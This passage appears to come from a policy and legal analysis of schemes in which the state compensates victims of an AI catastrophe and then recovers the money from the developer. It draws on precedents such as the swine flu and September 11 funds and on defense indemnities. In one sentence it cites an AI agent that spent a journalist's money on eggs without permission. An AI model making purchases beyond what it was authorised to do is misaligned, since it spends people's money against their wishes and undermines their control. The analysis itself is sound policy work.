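# Pay-and-recover: compensating the victims of an AI catastrophe and then suing the developer

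## Why a state might pay the victims of an AI catastrophe and then sue the developer

Under pay-and-recover, a payer, usually the state, compensates the victims of a large accident at once and then claims the money from whoever is responsible. In the AI version, the state would pay people whom an AI system had injured, bereaved or ruined. It would then sue the developer if it could prove a condition set beforehand, usually fault. Governments already have such arrangements for oil spills. For AI, the idea is still hardly more than a suggestion, although there are detailed proposals for several related ideas (public insurance, industry funds, stricter liability).

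### The basic terms

No agreed threshold separates a catastrophe from a bad accident. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). The AI company Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with a lower threshold for casualties, covering a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Insurers use the word for smaller losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, starts "catastrophic" at hundreds of millions of dollars and reserves "societal-scale" for scenarios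 above roughly $50 billion, which it considers all but uninsurable in ordinary private markets. The argument for public payment is strongest at that upper end, because a rich developer could pay for a $1 billion loss itself.

Third-party liability is a company's legal duty to compensate outsiders it has harmed, such as the families of hospital patients who die in a power cut caused by its system. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's liability to outsiders. If the state has indemnified the developer and the families win damages, the state pays them. A backstop is a public promise to pay losses above what the developer and its private insurers cover. The retention is the first part of a loss, which the developer bears itself. If a developer has a retention of $1 billion, private insurance for the next $4 billion and a public backstop above that, then after a $20 billion disaster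 the developer pays $1 billion, the insurers $4 billion and the state $15 billion.

### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a disaster costs $100 billion, and the developer is worth $50 billion and has no insurance. A court can order the company to pay the whole sum, but the victims can collect at most $50 billion. They would probably collect less, because secured lenders are paid first in a bankruptcy and the company's value is likely to fall once the news is out.

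Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages for which it is liable. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) argues that victims of such a company do not receive full compensation, and that the company has too little financial reason to be careful. Disasters costing $50 billion, $100 billion and $500 billion would all destroy the company, so liability gives its owners no reason to spend money on making the worst case less bad. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same argument and concludes that direct liability for harm is an ineffective way to regulate uninsurable risks.

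Larger companies have the same problem, since the possible losses grow too. For scale, Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

When part of the damage goes unpaid, governments in rich countries tend to step in, whether or not they promised to. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that a government cannot credibly commit to refusing relief after a major disaster or to letting a critical sector fail. For example, no compensation program for such attacks existed on September 11, 2001, but Congress created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund less than two weeks later, partly to protect the airlines from lawsuits. Trout and colleagues therefore describe the state as society's de facto insurer of last resort and warn that companies that expect a rescue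 will take more risk.

If the government is likely to pay anyway, refusing to plan saves it no money and loses it the chance to set terms. Trout and colleagues point out that if it commits beforehand, it can ask for security measures, transparency and contributions to the cost in return. A right to reclaim the money from a developer at fault would be another such term.

Many scholars are wary of promising public compensation for AI harms, because private firms with large commercial interests drive AI development and their output is not plainly a public good. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) contrasts AI with vaccines and the rescue of financial systems, where public money has a clearer justification. Few scholars therefore favor a scheme that the state underwrites entirely, except where governments take part in the risky activity or benefit directly from it. Recovering the money from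 the developer partly answers this objection, because it makes the public payment more like an advance, but taxpayers still bear whatever the developer cannot repay. No compensation scheme covers the extreme scenarios that worry many AI researchers, since, as Trout notes, governments are also judgment-proof when the risk is existential.

### From the disaster to the collection of the money

A scheme begins with an official finding that the event was large enough to qualify and that a covered AI system caused it. Both can be hard to establish. The Future of Life Institute bill counts harm either per event or over any twelve-month period, so it would also cover a series of smaller failures of one model. Causation is likely to be harder to establish than size if, for example, criminals used two companies' models and some ordinary software to attack a power grid.

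Victims then file claims with an administrative body and do not have to show that anyone was at fault. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sees this as the main attraction of no-fault compensation, because administrators need only verify that harm occurred and that it falls in a covered category. He adds that the body would need schedules setting the compensation for each category. Lawmakers also have to decide whether a person who takes the money may still sue. The September 11 fund required claimants to give up their lawsuits, and *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes the legal scholar Pearl's proposal for a fund that would set the same condition for victims of self-driving car crashes. Without a waiver or an offset, a developer could pay for the same injury twice, once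 to the victim and once to the state.

The state pays victims from the treasury or a standing fund without waiting for a ruling on fault. Victims get money sooner this way, but they may get less of it. According to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, guarantee schemes typically pay only part of the loss because their budgets are limited, whereas a plaintiff who wins in court receives full compensation.

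Investigators meanwhile try to establish what went wrong. Trout and colleagues describe a proper inquiry for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human supervision. Investigators would use logs and records of which version was running to reconstruct the inputs the system received, its outputs and the steps in between. They would then examine whether the organization's staff ignored warnings from tests before release, whether the monitoring thresholds were sensible, and whether human oversight worked. If nobody kept the records, the claims adjuster has little more than the company's own account.

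The prospect of a lawsuit makes evidence harder to gather. Trout and colleagues report evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury forensic findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. Under pay-and-recover, the developer holds most of the evidence and knows that the state may sue it. To recover anything, a government would therefore have to require developers to keep records well before a disaster, and probably penalize them for destroying those records.

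If the evidence supports a claim, the state sues or negotiates a settlement. Its claim may rest on the victims' own rights, a statute or a contract with the developer, and the basis it chooses affects what it must prove. The state must then collect the money, and here it faces the judgment-proof problem again. In the example, it has paid out $100 billion but can collect no more than $50 billion from the developer, even if it wins on every point. Because the state paid the victims first, taxpayers bear the shortfall instead of the victims.

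### Suing, insuring or taxing the industry instead

A government could choose ordinary lawsuits, a backstop with no right of recovery, or a levy on the whole industry. The table shows each option applied to the same $100 billion loss and $50 billion developer, without private insurance and with public schemes compensating victims in full.

| Arrangement | What victims receive | What the developer pays | Who bears the rest |
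|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort suits | At most $50 billion, after winning in court or settling | At most $50 billion | Victims |
| Backstop with no recovery | $100 billion, soon after the event | Its retention and any fee | Taxpayers |
| Industry levy | $100 billion, if the fund is large enough | Its share of the levy | Other developers |
| Pay-and-recover | $100 billion, soon after the event | At most $50 billion, if the state proves its case | Taxpayers |

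In an ordinary tort suit, the person harmed sues for damages and must usually prove negligence or a defective product. The Future of Life Institute regards that burden as impossible when the relevant design and training decisions are known only inside a few laboratories. Its model bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not need to prove fault or defect. It would cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. It would also allow class actions, let attorneys general seek civil penalties, and void contracts that shift a developer's liability to its customers. The institute's summary of the bill mentions no public payment or fund. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat circulated draft legislation on October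 7, 2026 to help people sue AI developers.

Strict liability removes the problem of proof but does not give the developer more money to pay claims. To make more money available, Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, borrows from nuclear law and proposes making the developer strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic AI events, up to a cap, and requiring it to buy insurance. He argues that bankruptcy already caps liability in practice, so a legal cap would be an improvement if it were set well above what developers could pay and backed by the required insurance. He doubts that a cap much above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mostly reduce the amount of AI development.

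The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes another answer within tort law. Courts would award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the uninsurable risk while it still has money. Trout objects that such awards may violate constitutional due process, that informative near misses may be rare, and that juries would estimate the link to a larger disaster inconsistently. A company facing such unpredictable awards might spend on lawyers before it spent on safety.

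Trout has proposed a mandatory indemnity program in which the government would not recover its payments from the developer after a disaster. The developer's incentive to reduce risk would come entirely from a fee paid beforehand. Every company training a model above a set level of computing power would have to join and pay the fee for each training run. The fee should reflect the risk, but the companies know more about that risk than the government does. Trout therefore proposes regularly surveying independent experts, officials, insurers and the developers themselves. The survey would include questions such as how likely a model trained on a given amount of computation is to cause a particular disaster within a given time.

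The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If respondents expected 10 percent of the group to pick an answer and 30 percent picked it, that answer scores the logarithm of three. Answers rarer than predicted score below zero. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that a respondent who expects most others to answer honestly, and who has no other stake in the result, does best by answering honestly too. Developers do have another stake, since a low risk estimate means a low fee. Trout suggests leaving a company's answers out when calculating its own fee, or raising the survey payments until they outweigh the incentive to understate the risk, and he wants independent experts to form the great majority of respondents.

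The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing, which favors projects with many backers. In its standard form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which $12 million is public money, whereas $4 million from a single developer attracts no public money.

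Trout's program contains no right of recovery. He prefers a known charge beforehand to a large and uncertain one afterwards, and expects less litigation as a result. The program's effect on safety then depends on whether the fee reflects how much care a company takes. Trout criticizes the fees in the US nuclear indemnity scheme because regulators calculated them from a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could lower its fee only by designing a smaller plant. A fee based almost entirely on training computation would have much the same defect. He also accepts that both the survey method and the matching formula need more testing. A fault claim after the event could hold a developer liable for carelessness that the fee had missed, which is a reason to consider combining the fee with a right of recovery.

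The layered backstop in Trout and colleagues leaves more of the risk with private companies. It follows the Price-Anderson Act, the US statute on liability for nuclear accidents, under which conventional insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government comes after that. For AI, the industry layer might be a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together. Trout and colleagues present the scheme as a preliminary sketch, and many of them work for insurers and brokers, which would gain from a public layer above their own. They acknowledge the danger of free cover, calling the federal backstop for terrorism insurance a straight subsidy and citing evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking. But their list of what a government could demand in return for its promise does not include repayment by a developer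 at fault. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson, 2025) also models public AI insurance on Price-Anderson.

**A levy on the industry.** Under a levy, all developers pay for a disaster that one of them causes, either through regular contributions to a fund or through a bill afterwards. Friedman proposes a bill afterwards, which he calls shared residual liability. The responsible company pays first, and the other frontier firms cover the excess in proportion to their own riskiness, which regulators would estimate from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman thinks making the company pay until it has nothing left is probably the cleanest guard against carelessness, but he doubts that it is the best rule for AI, because the collapse of a firm close to a safety breakthrough could set back that work and pass its staff and assets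 to less scrupulous owners. The other firms could instead start paying above a fixed sum. If the developer in the example had to pay until it had nothing left, it would pay $50 billion and its competitors would divide the other $50 billion. Friedman expects shared liability to make companies watch one another and share safety tools, because each could have to pay for a disaster that another caused.

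He acknowledges that the incentive disappears if courts seldom find the first company liable, because its competitors then have little to fear. His pandemic figure of $16 trillion is also more than any group of AI companies could cover. A levy also charges careful firms for a careless firm's disaster, although Friedman's formula would soften this by giving safer firms a smaller share.

No-fault funds collect the money in advance. Haykel points to the US vaccine injury program, which has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s from industry contributions. He sees several obstacles to copying it for AI. Administrators lack the loss data they would need to set contributions. If membership is voluntary, the safest developers may leave to avoid subsidizing the rest. A company that knows a common fund will pay for its failures may also invest less in preventing them.

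### The AI proposals that come closest

Haykel's answer to that last difficulty is the closest the AI proposals above come to pay-and-recover. He describes the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, a US fund that compensates people when the polluter cannot or will not pay and then seeks to recover its costs from the polluter. He argues that the scheme preserves deterrence because it only postpones the polluter's liability. AI schemes "could conceivably draw inspiration" from this, he writes, but he does not develop the idea. He is also concerned with much smaller harms than a catastrophe. One of his leading cases is an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, and the pilot program he sketches would cover unauthorized financial transactions.

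Friedman briefly mentions that the payments other firms make could be loans, which the responsible company would have to repay over time. This would be a form of pay-and-recover with the industry in the state's place. It would help only if the company survives, so it fits the versions of his scheme in which competitors start paying before the responsible firm runs out of money.

None of these proposals sets out a complete scheme for a state to recover compensation from the developer after an AI catastrophe, with a public payer, a defined ground for recovery and a procedure for bringing the claim. The parts exist separately, and combining them raises no obvious problem in principle. For instance, a no-fault fund could pay victims without making them sue, and keep the right to sue the developer itself under ordinary tort law, which would preserve some deterrence.

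The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, so people harmed by defective AI systems can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive also appears to let member states use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably not funded from public revenue, for victims who go unpaid because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. Governments planning to rely on this provision should check the final wording of Article 8. On this reading, it suits an industry-financed fund for the victims of a bankrupt developer much better than a treasury that pays everyone first and then sues a solvent developer.

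## Subrogation, statutory recourse and reimbursement agreements

The state's claim against the developer may rest on the victims' own rights, a statute or a contract. In each case it is a form of recourse, the general term for a payer's later claim against whoever is responsible. The state may lose on one basis and win on another on the same facts.

In subrogation, the payer takes over the victim's own claim. Home insurers do this routinely. If a plumber floods a flat, the insurer pays the owner and then sues the plumber in the owner's place. The insurer acquires the claim as the owner held it, so it cannot win a case the owner would have lost. It can usually recover no more than it paid.

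Statutory recourse is a right that the legislature gives directly to the payer. The state can recover if the facts satisfy the statute, even if the victim had a weak claim against the developer or none. The legislature decides what the state must prove and which defences the developer keeps.

A reimbursement agreement is a contract in which the developer promises to repay the government in specified cases. The government could ask for one in exchange for an indemnity, a license or a public contract. The agreement binds only the companies that sign it, so a firm that released a model for free download and never dealt with the government would owe nothing under it. A developer's parent company would also owe nothing unless it had signed a guarantee.

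| Question | Subrogation | Statutory recourse | Reimbursement agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose right is it? | The victim's, which passes to the state | The state's own | The state's own |
| Which defences does the developer keep? | All those it had against the victim | Those the statute leaves it | Those the contract and general contract law leave it |
| Does a cap on victims' claims also cap the state? | Yes | Usually only if the statute extends it | Usually only if the contract repeats it |
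| Must the state prove fault? | Only if the victim would have had to | If the statute requires it | If the contract requires it |

Whether a liability cap limits what the state can recover depends on how the legislature words it. A cap on the developer's total liability probably applies to a state suing in its own right, but a cap on each victim's claim does not obviously do so. Subrogation is sometimes the state's easiest route where fault is concerned. If the law makes a manufacturer strictly liable for a defective product, a state that takes over a victim's claim does not have to prove carelessness, just as the victim would not.

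### One death under each route

Suppose an AI system helps criminals shut down a power grid and a hospital patient dies. The state pays her family $1 million. If the family had a good claim against the developer for the full sum, and the recourse statute and the reimbursement agreement both cover the case, the state can recover $1 million by any of the three routes. The routes give different results when the family's claim has a weakness.

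The state's subrogated claim can expire before the state is ready to sue, because the limitation period generally runs from the victim's loss rather than the state's payment. If a victim's family has two years from the death to sue, and the state takes eighteen months to pay them and another year to investigate, the state's claim is out of time. A statute could give the state its own period, for example three years from the day it paid. Under a reimbursement agreement, time would normally start to run when the developer failed to repay what it owed.

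Now suppose the family sued in time but the law capped damages for a death at $400,000. The state recovers $400,000 through subrogation, and taxpayers bear the other $600,000. If a statute or contract with no such cap gives the state its own right of recovery, it can recover the full $1 million.

A harder case is one in which the criminals used models from two developers and nobody can tell which model produced the decisive code. The family would have had to show that a particular developer's model more likely than not caused the death, and an even chance is not enough. The state therefore loses against both developers if it relies on subrogation. (Some American courts have divided liability by market share among makers of identical drugs, but the exception is narrow and two AI models are not identical products.)

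If a statute gives the state a right to recover losses that "the developer's negligence caused", the state still has to show which developer caused the loss. To remove that burden, the legislature would have to add a rule on uncertain causes, for instance that each developer pays half unless it proves that its model played no part. A contract could contain the same rule, but it would work only if both developers had signed.

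### A state that has indemnified the developer

Under the anti-subrogation rule, an insurer generally cannot use subrogation against its own policyholder for the loss it insured. If a driver with liability insurance injures a pedestrian, the insurer pays the pedestrian but cannot then take over the pedestrian's claim and sue the driver, who bought the policy to cover that liability. The rule also removes a conflict of interest, since an insurer that could sue its policyholder afterwards would have less reason to defend the policyholder well. The details and exceptions vary by jurisdiction.

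A state that has indemnified a developer is in much the same position as that insurer. If it pays the family $1 million, takes over their claim and wins a judgment for that amount, the developer can present the judgment to the state under the indemnity, and the state has to pay it. The lawsuit would be circular even if a court declined to treat the state as an insurer.

This obstacle does not arise if the state has compensated victims without promising the developer anything. A relief fund could therefore sue the developer after a disaster where an indemnitor that had paid the same sum could not. A government that wants to indemnify developers and still recover from those at fault has to reserve that right in the indemnity contract or in a statute. UK law gives motor insurers a right of this kind, which lets them recover from their own policyholders in some cases.

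Another way to avoid the circle is an exclusion, under which the state does not pay at all if the covered party has misbehaved. *Contractual Indemnification of Government Contractors* (Grad, 1991) describes one in the US Superfund law on hazardous waste. The government may indemnify cleanup contractors for negligence, but not for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. This protects the treasury at the expense of some victims, who must collect from the contractor itself. If the same rule applied to AI, victims of the most reckless developers could sue only the developer, which might be bankrupt.

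### Standard Oil and the need for an act of Congress

In the United States, a government may have no claim against the developer even if it has promised the developer nothing. In February 1944, a Standard Oil truck hit a soldier named John Etzel in Los Angeles. The government spent $123.45 on his hospital treatment and $69.31 on his pay while he was disabled. Etzel accepted $300 from the company and signed a release of all his claims. The government then sued the company to recover the $192.76 it had spent. It told the Supreme Court that the War Department had referred more than 450 such cases to the Justice Department in three years and was receiving reports of about 40 more each month.

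The government won at trial and lost on appeal. In *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of California* (1947), Justice Rutledge held for the Supreme Court that the government could not recover. He decided that federal law governed the question, because the government's rights should not vary with the state a soldier was in. But he declined to create a new federal claim, reasoning that federal courts have less freedom than state courts to create liabilities and that the dispute was fundamentally about federal finances, which are for Congress to manage. Congress had long known that wrongdoers cost the government money, and had legislated when it wanted protection. He added that the United States, unlike an ordinary plaintiff, could create the liability itself at any time.

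Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that a company that negligently injures a civilian has to pay for the hospital treatment and lost earnings, even if a husband or parent bore the cost. He saw no reason for taxpayers to relieve the company of that expense because the victim was a soldier, and he noted that an English court had let the Treasury recover in a similar case in 1935. His fairness argument is hard to answer, and it applies equally to a developer whose victims the state has paid. But Rutledge's reasoning for the majority was about which branch of government should decide, and under that ruling a federal compensation fund still needs Congress to give it a right to recover.

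The government had a duty to look after Etzel, and the Court still rejected its claim. A government that chose to pay the victims of an AI disaster, with no prior obligation, would probably have a weaker claim. Congress appears to have filled part of the gap with the Medical Care Recovery Act of 1962, which concerns the cost of treatment the government provides. Federal lawyers would need to check the act's scope, but a law about medical care is unlikely to help the government reclaim payments for ruined businesses or damaged homes.

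The older common law of indemnity is an unpromising substitute. "Indemnity" here means a right to full reimbursement, not a promise of protection. According to Grad, it arises when two parties are liable to a third and one of them has discharged the liability they share. A government that compensates AI victims out of public funds is usually not liable to them, so it would struggle to meet the first condition. Grad adds that the rules vary between American states, and cites the torts scholar Prosser's view that it is hard to predict when courts will order reimbursement.

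Rutledge did leave open cases in which the government has simply succeeded to someone else's rights under state law. A fund could try to use this exception by requiring victims to assign their claims to it before paying them. But some states restrict the assignment of personal injury claims, and the fund would inherit every weakness in the claims it received.

Etzel's $300 settlement illustrates one such weakness. The court of appeals had held that his release covered his lost wages and medical expenses, so it ended any right of subrogation the government might have had without a statute. After an AI disaster, a developer could offer small, quick settlements to thousands of people before the state set up its fund. Each release would reduce what the state could later recover through subrogation.

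### The swine flu program of 1976

In 1976, Congress created the kind of right that Standard Oil requires, when the government planned to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Vaccine manufacturers could not get full liability insurance. They threatened to stop production and withhold the vaccine they had already made, according to GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress.

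Under the U.S. Congress' *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976*, people injured by the vaccine could sue only the United States, not the program's participants, who included manufacturers, distributors, clinics giving free vaccinations and medical staff. Victims could use any theory of liability that state law would have allowed against a participant, including negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. According to a 1976 memorandum held by the Ford Library Museum, however, the bill would not absolve the participants.

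After paying a victim, the government could recover the damages and its litigation costs from a participant that had been negligent or had failed to carry out its contract with the United States. The right applied "notwithstanding any provision of State law", so a manufacturer could not rely on a state rule that barred such claims. Grad calls this a right of subrogation. The text fits statutory recourse better, because it gives the government a separate right with its own conditions and does not transfer the victim's claim to the government.

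The government's right to recover was narrower than the victims' claims. A patient could win on strict liability even if the manufacturer had taken every reasonable precaution, and the government would then have to pay the patient and could not recover the money. Congress intended this because it had found that participants needed protection against liability "for other than their own negligence". Congress also limited recovery to the portion of the damages that resulted from the participant's own failure. If the government had paid a hundred patients and a contaminated batch had injured ten of them, it could recover only what it had paid those ten.

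Two further provisions dealt with problems that an AI scheme would also face. Participants had to cooperate in the government's defense of the claims. If one refused, a court could revoke its protected status and put it back in the case as the defendant. The administration also had to report to Congress every six months on its recovery claims, with "a detailed statement of the reasons for not seeking such recovery".

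The program stopped in December 1976, after an outbreak of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal neurological disease with a possible link to the vaccine. About 45 million people had received the vaccine. GAO reports that by October 1980, claimants had filed 3,965 administrative claims and 1,384 lawsuits, and the government had paid about $13.2 million. The final payout was probably higher, because 1,157 of the lawsuits were still pending. Compensation was also not especially fast, since claims that ended in a settlement took an average of 611 days to process.

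GAO (1979) found that the government had not yet sued any manufacturer for negligence, because no claim had reached the point of showing that a manufacturer was negligent. It is unclear whether the government later recovered anything.

The way the government handled the victims' cases may have made such a showing less likely. According to the opinion in *Padgett v. United States*, reproduced on CaseMine, the government agreed that claimants with Guillain-Barré syndrome had to prove only that the vaccine had caused it, without establishing a theory of liability. This must have spared many sick people a difficult trial, but it also meant their cases produced no findings about the manufacturers' conduct. To recover from the manufacturers, the government would have had to investigate and prove negligence separately.

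The manufacturers also had little to fear from a recovery suit. GAO found that they had arranged $230 million of cover against one. They self-insured the first $10 million and bought the other $220 million from insurance companies for a premium of $8.7 million. The government funded both the self-insurance and the premium as costs of producing the vaccine, although it was entitled to the return of any unused self-insurance. If it had won a recovery suit, the first $10 million would have come from money it had supplied, and the next $220 million from insurers whose premium it had paid.

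The government was therefore paying to insure manufacturers against its own claims. By October 1980, victims had received less than the $18.7 million the government had put up. The recovery clause did not stop manufacturers from passing their insurance costs on to the government, and an AI developer with a large government contract could try to do the same.

Grad reports that people often cite the program as proof that a government guarantee attracts claims nobody would otherwise have brought. GAO's count of only 27 other vaccine claims against the government since 1963 is consistent with that. But the comparison is weak evidence, because before 1976 the government had never run a vaccination campaign this large or accepted the manufacturers' liability.

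### The childhood vaccine act of 1986

Ten years later Congress set up a permanent no-fault program for injuries from childhood vaccines, and this time it chose subrogation. Under the *Subrogation* section of the United States Code (2010), once the program's trust fund has compensated someone, it takes over all of that person's rights regarding the injury or death, but it may not recover more than it paid. The section sets no separate fault requirement, so the fund must prove whatever the injured person would have had to prove.

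The limits on those claims also apply to the fund. Hickey and Rogers (2025) explain in *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* that people dissatisfied with the program's award may sue, subject to restrictions on the manufacturers' liability. If a restriction would have defeated the patient's lawsuit, it should also defeat the fund's. Congress wrote the restrictions to keep manufacturers in the market, and a subrogation clause leaves them in place.

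Haykel notes that the program has paid more than $4 billion, and *Dispelling Vaccine Legal Myths* reports just over 10,000 compensated claims from 2006 to 2023. It is unclear whether the program has recovered anything from a manufacturer. It has less reason to try than a fund financed by general taxation, because its money comes partly from excise taxes on the vaccines. A company that lost a recovery suit would pay again for a risk that the tax on its products already covers. An AI fund financed by a levy on developers would face the same objection, unless the legislature explained that the levy paid for accidents in which the developer was not at fault and that the right of recovery applied only where it was.

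### The September 11 fund

The September 11 fund made claimants give up their lawsuits and also gave the government a right of subrogation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives the United States all of a compensated victim's potential claims against third parties who were legally responsible. It also states that a payment from the fund is neither an award of damages nor a settlement of the victim's claim against a third party. Without that wording, an airline might have argued that the payment had ended the victim's claim, leaving the government nothing to take over.

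Congress had also capped the airlines' liability, broadly at the level of their insurance, to keep lawsuits from ruining them, and it later extended the protection to other possible defendants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001*, one of the amending acts, Public Law 107-71, made clear that the caps also applied to the United States if it used its right of subrogation. The caps would probably have applied anyway, since the government was taking over capped claims. Congress had considered the treasury's interest in recovering the money and put the companies' survival first.

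The first fund is usually said to have paid about $7 billion. It is unclear whether the government ever used its right to recover any of it. Private insurers, which had paid for property damage and lost business, did sue airlines and security companies in subrogation. Clifford Law Offices' *Second Circuit Affirms $1.2 Billion 9/11 Property Damage Settlement* reports that a federal appeals court affirmed a $1.2 billion settlement of the property claims. Subrogation was therefore workable after the attacks, at least for businesses with large insured losses.

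A liability cap also puts the state in conflict with everyone else who has a claim. If a developer's total liability is capped at $5 billion and uncompensated victims have claims for $5 billion, every dollar the state collects reduces what those victims can get. Private insurers had no reason to limit their claims for the victims' sake, but a government might. An AI statute could avoid this conflict by ranking the state behind victims who have not been fully compensated.

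### A right that does not depend on the victims' claims

The swine flu act is the most useful of these models for AI because it gave the government a claim of its own. A legislature adapting it would have to decide in advance what happens when the victim's claim is late, capped, settled or impossible to prove.

The time limit is the simplest part. The statute could let the state sue within a fixed period after its last payment or after the official investigation ends. It would also need an outer limit, so that a developer and its insurers did not face the risk of a suit for decades.

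The statute needs an express rule on releases. It could provide that no settlement between a developer and a victim reduces the state's claim to recover what the state has paid, while crediting the developer for what it has already paid for the same injury. The same rule should cover terms of service. Many victims of an AI disaster would never have dealt with the developer, but some would be customers who might have accepted terms limiting its liability. Those terms would bind the state if it relied on subrogation, but need not if it sued in its own right.

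Caps on liability are more contentious. Developers could fairly object to a statute that lets the state recover more than the victims could have claimed. Whether a cap should also bind the state depends on the cap's purpose. If the legislature capped liability to keep the company in business, as after September 11, an uncapped claim by the state would defeat that purpose. If the cap exists only to restrain large awards to individuals, the developer has no good reason to pay less when the state sues. The legislature could also set a separate, higher limit for the state's claim, which would give insurers a known maximum.

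When the cause is uncertain, the statute could adopt the rule from the power grid example and require every developer whose model the criminals used to pay an equal share unless it proved that its model had played no part. This would shift the burden of proof to the companies that hold the logs. But it could be unfair to a small developer whose model contributed almost nothing, so a court would need the power to adjust the shares. The rule would not help if investigators could not identify any of the models.

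The swine flu program penalized a manufacturer that refused to cooperate by making it the defendant again. That made sense when a patient's claim was small and the manufacturer was solvent. After a $100 billion AI disaster, the same penalty would hurt the victims by replacing the state with a bankrupt developer as the defendant. A better penalty would leave the state's payments in place and let the court presume the developer was at fault if it had destroyed or withheld records.

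The state could keep subrogation as a second option alongside its own right of recourse. If its own right required proof of gross negligence but the victims had strict liability claims, the state could still bring the victims' claims, subject to the limits on those claims and without recovering the same money twice. This would avoid a problem with the swine flu act, under which the government had to pay strict liability claims that it could not pass on. It would also make the gross negligence requirement matter less, since a careful developer might still have to repay the state. A legislature that wanted to protect careful developers would have to exclude subrogation explicitly.

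Ideally the legislature would settle all of this before a disaster. Rutledge refused to create the government's claim in 1947 partly because it would take defendants by surprise, and a developer could make the same complaint about a statute passed after the event. Companies in trouble may also have more influence by then. Congress wrote the September 11 rules after the attacks, and its amendment on recovery protected the defendants.

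## How Public Law 85-804 and the US launch indemnity treat a party at fault

A government that agrees in advance to cover a developer's liability can exclude misconduct by the developer, or it can pay the victims and keep the right to recover the money from the developer. Two American indemnities, for defense contractors and for rocket launches, are obvious models for AI, but neither is a pay-and-recover scheme. The defense indemnity obliges the government to pay for outsiders' losses even when the contractor's executives caused them deliberately, and mostly stops it from recovering the money. The launch indemnity excludes deliberate wrongdoing, so the victims have to collect from the launch company.

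### Who bears the loss under each

Suppose a developer deliberately ignores a known danger and causes $10 billion of harm. It has no insurance and can pay $4 billion.

| Term on misconduct | Victims receive | Developer pays | Taxpayers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the state covers everything) | $10 billion | Nothing | $10 billion |
| Exclusion | $4 billion | $4 billion | Nothing |
| Recourse | $10 billion | $4 billion | $6 billion |

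An exclusion and a right of recourse cost the developer the same amount if the state sues. Victims bear the other $6 billion under an exclusion, and taxpayers bear it under recourse.

An exclusion also gives the victims' lawyers a reason to leave out the worst evidence against the developer, and the state a reason to produce it. If the lawyers prove that the developer was careless, the state pays their clients in full, but if they prove that it acted deliberately, their clients can collect only from the developer, which may be bankrupt. Under recourse, the victims already have their money, and only the state needs to prove misconduct.

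Payment is also likely to be slower, because the state has to know whether the exclusion applies before it can pay, and after an AI disaster that could take years of investigation. But an exclusion costs taxpayers less and does not depend on the government's willingness to bring a second lawsuit.

### The standard clause for defense contractors

Public Law 85-804, enacted in 1958, lets the president free agencies with national defense functions from many of the usual contract rules when this would "facilitate the national defense". Grad points out that the act never mentions indemnities, which come from the executive order that implements it. The Senate committee that reported on the bill expected agencies to need indemnities mostly for military nuclear power and volatile missile fuels, because insurers would not fully cover those risks.

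Agencies use a standard contract term, clause 52.250-1 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984). Paragraph (a) defines the contractor's "principal officials", the people whose misconduct counts, as the directors, officers, managers and other representatives who supervise substantially all of the business, substantially all of the operations at a site where the company performs the contract, or a separate and complete major industrial operation connected with the contract.

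At an AI company, the chief executive would count as a principal official, and so would the manager of a data center where the company does the contract work. The head of a testing team probably would not. If an engineer deliberately switched off a safety monitor and no principal official was involved, the company would keep its full indemnity.

Paragraph (b) lists what the government covers:

- claims by outsiders, including the contractor's employees, for death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, with reasonable legal costs
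- damage to the contractor's own property
- damage to the government's property, for which the contractor would otherwise have to pay

The list does not mention purely financial losses. If an AI system emptied people's bank accounts or cost businesses a month's sales, the victims would have to argue that they had lost property or the use of it.

Under paragraph (c), the loss must result from a risk that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear. The government pays only what insurance or another source does not, and the contractor pays its insurance deductible. If the contractor later reduces its insurance, the government's share does not increase.

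If willful misconduct or lack of good faith by one of the contractor's principal officials caused the loss, paragraph (d) removes the contractor's cover for damage to its own property and for government claims "other than those arising through subrogation". Paragraph (d) does not exclude outsiders' claims, so the government still has to cover them.

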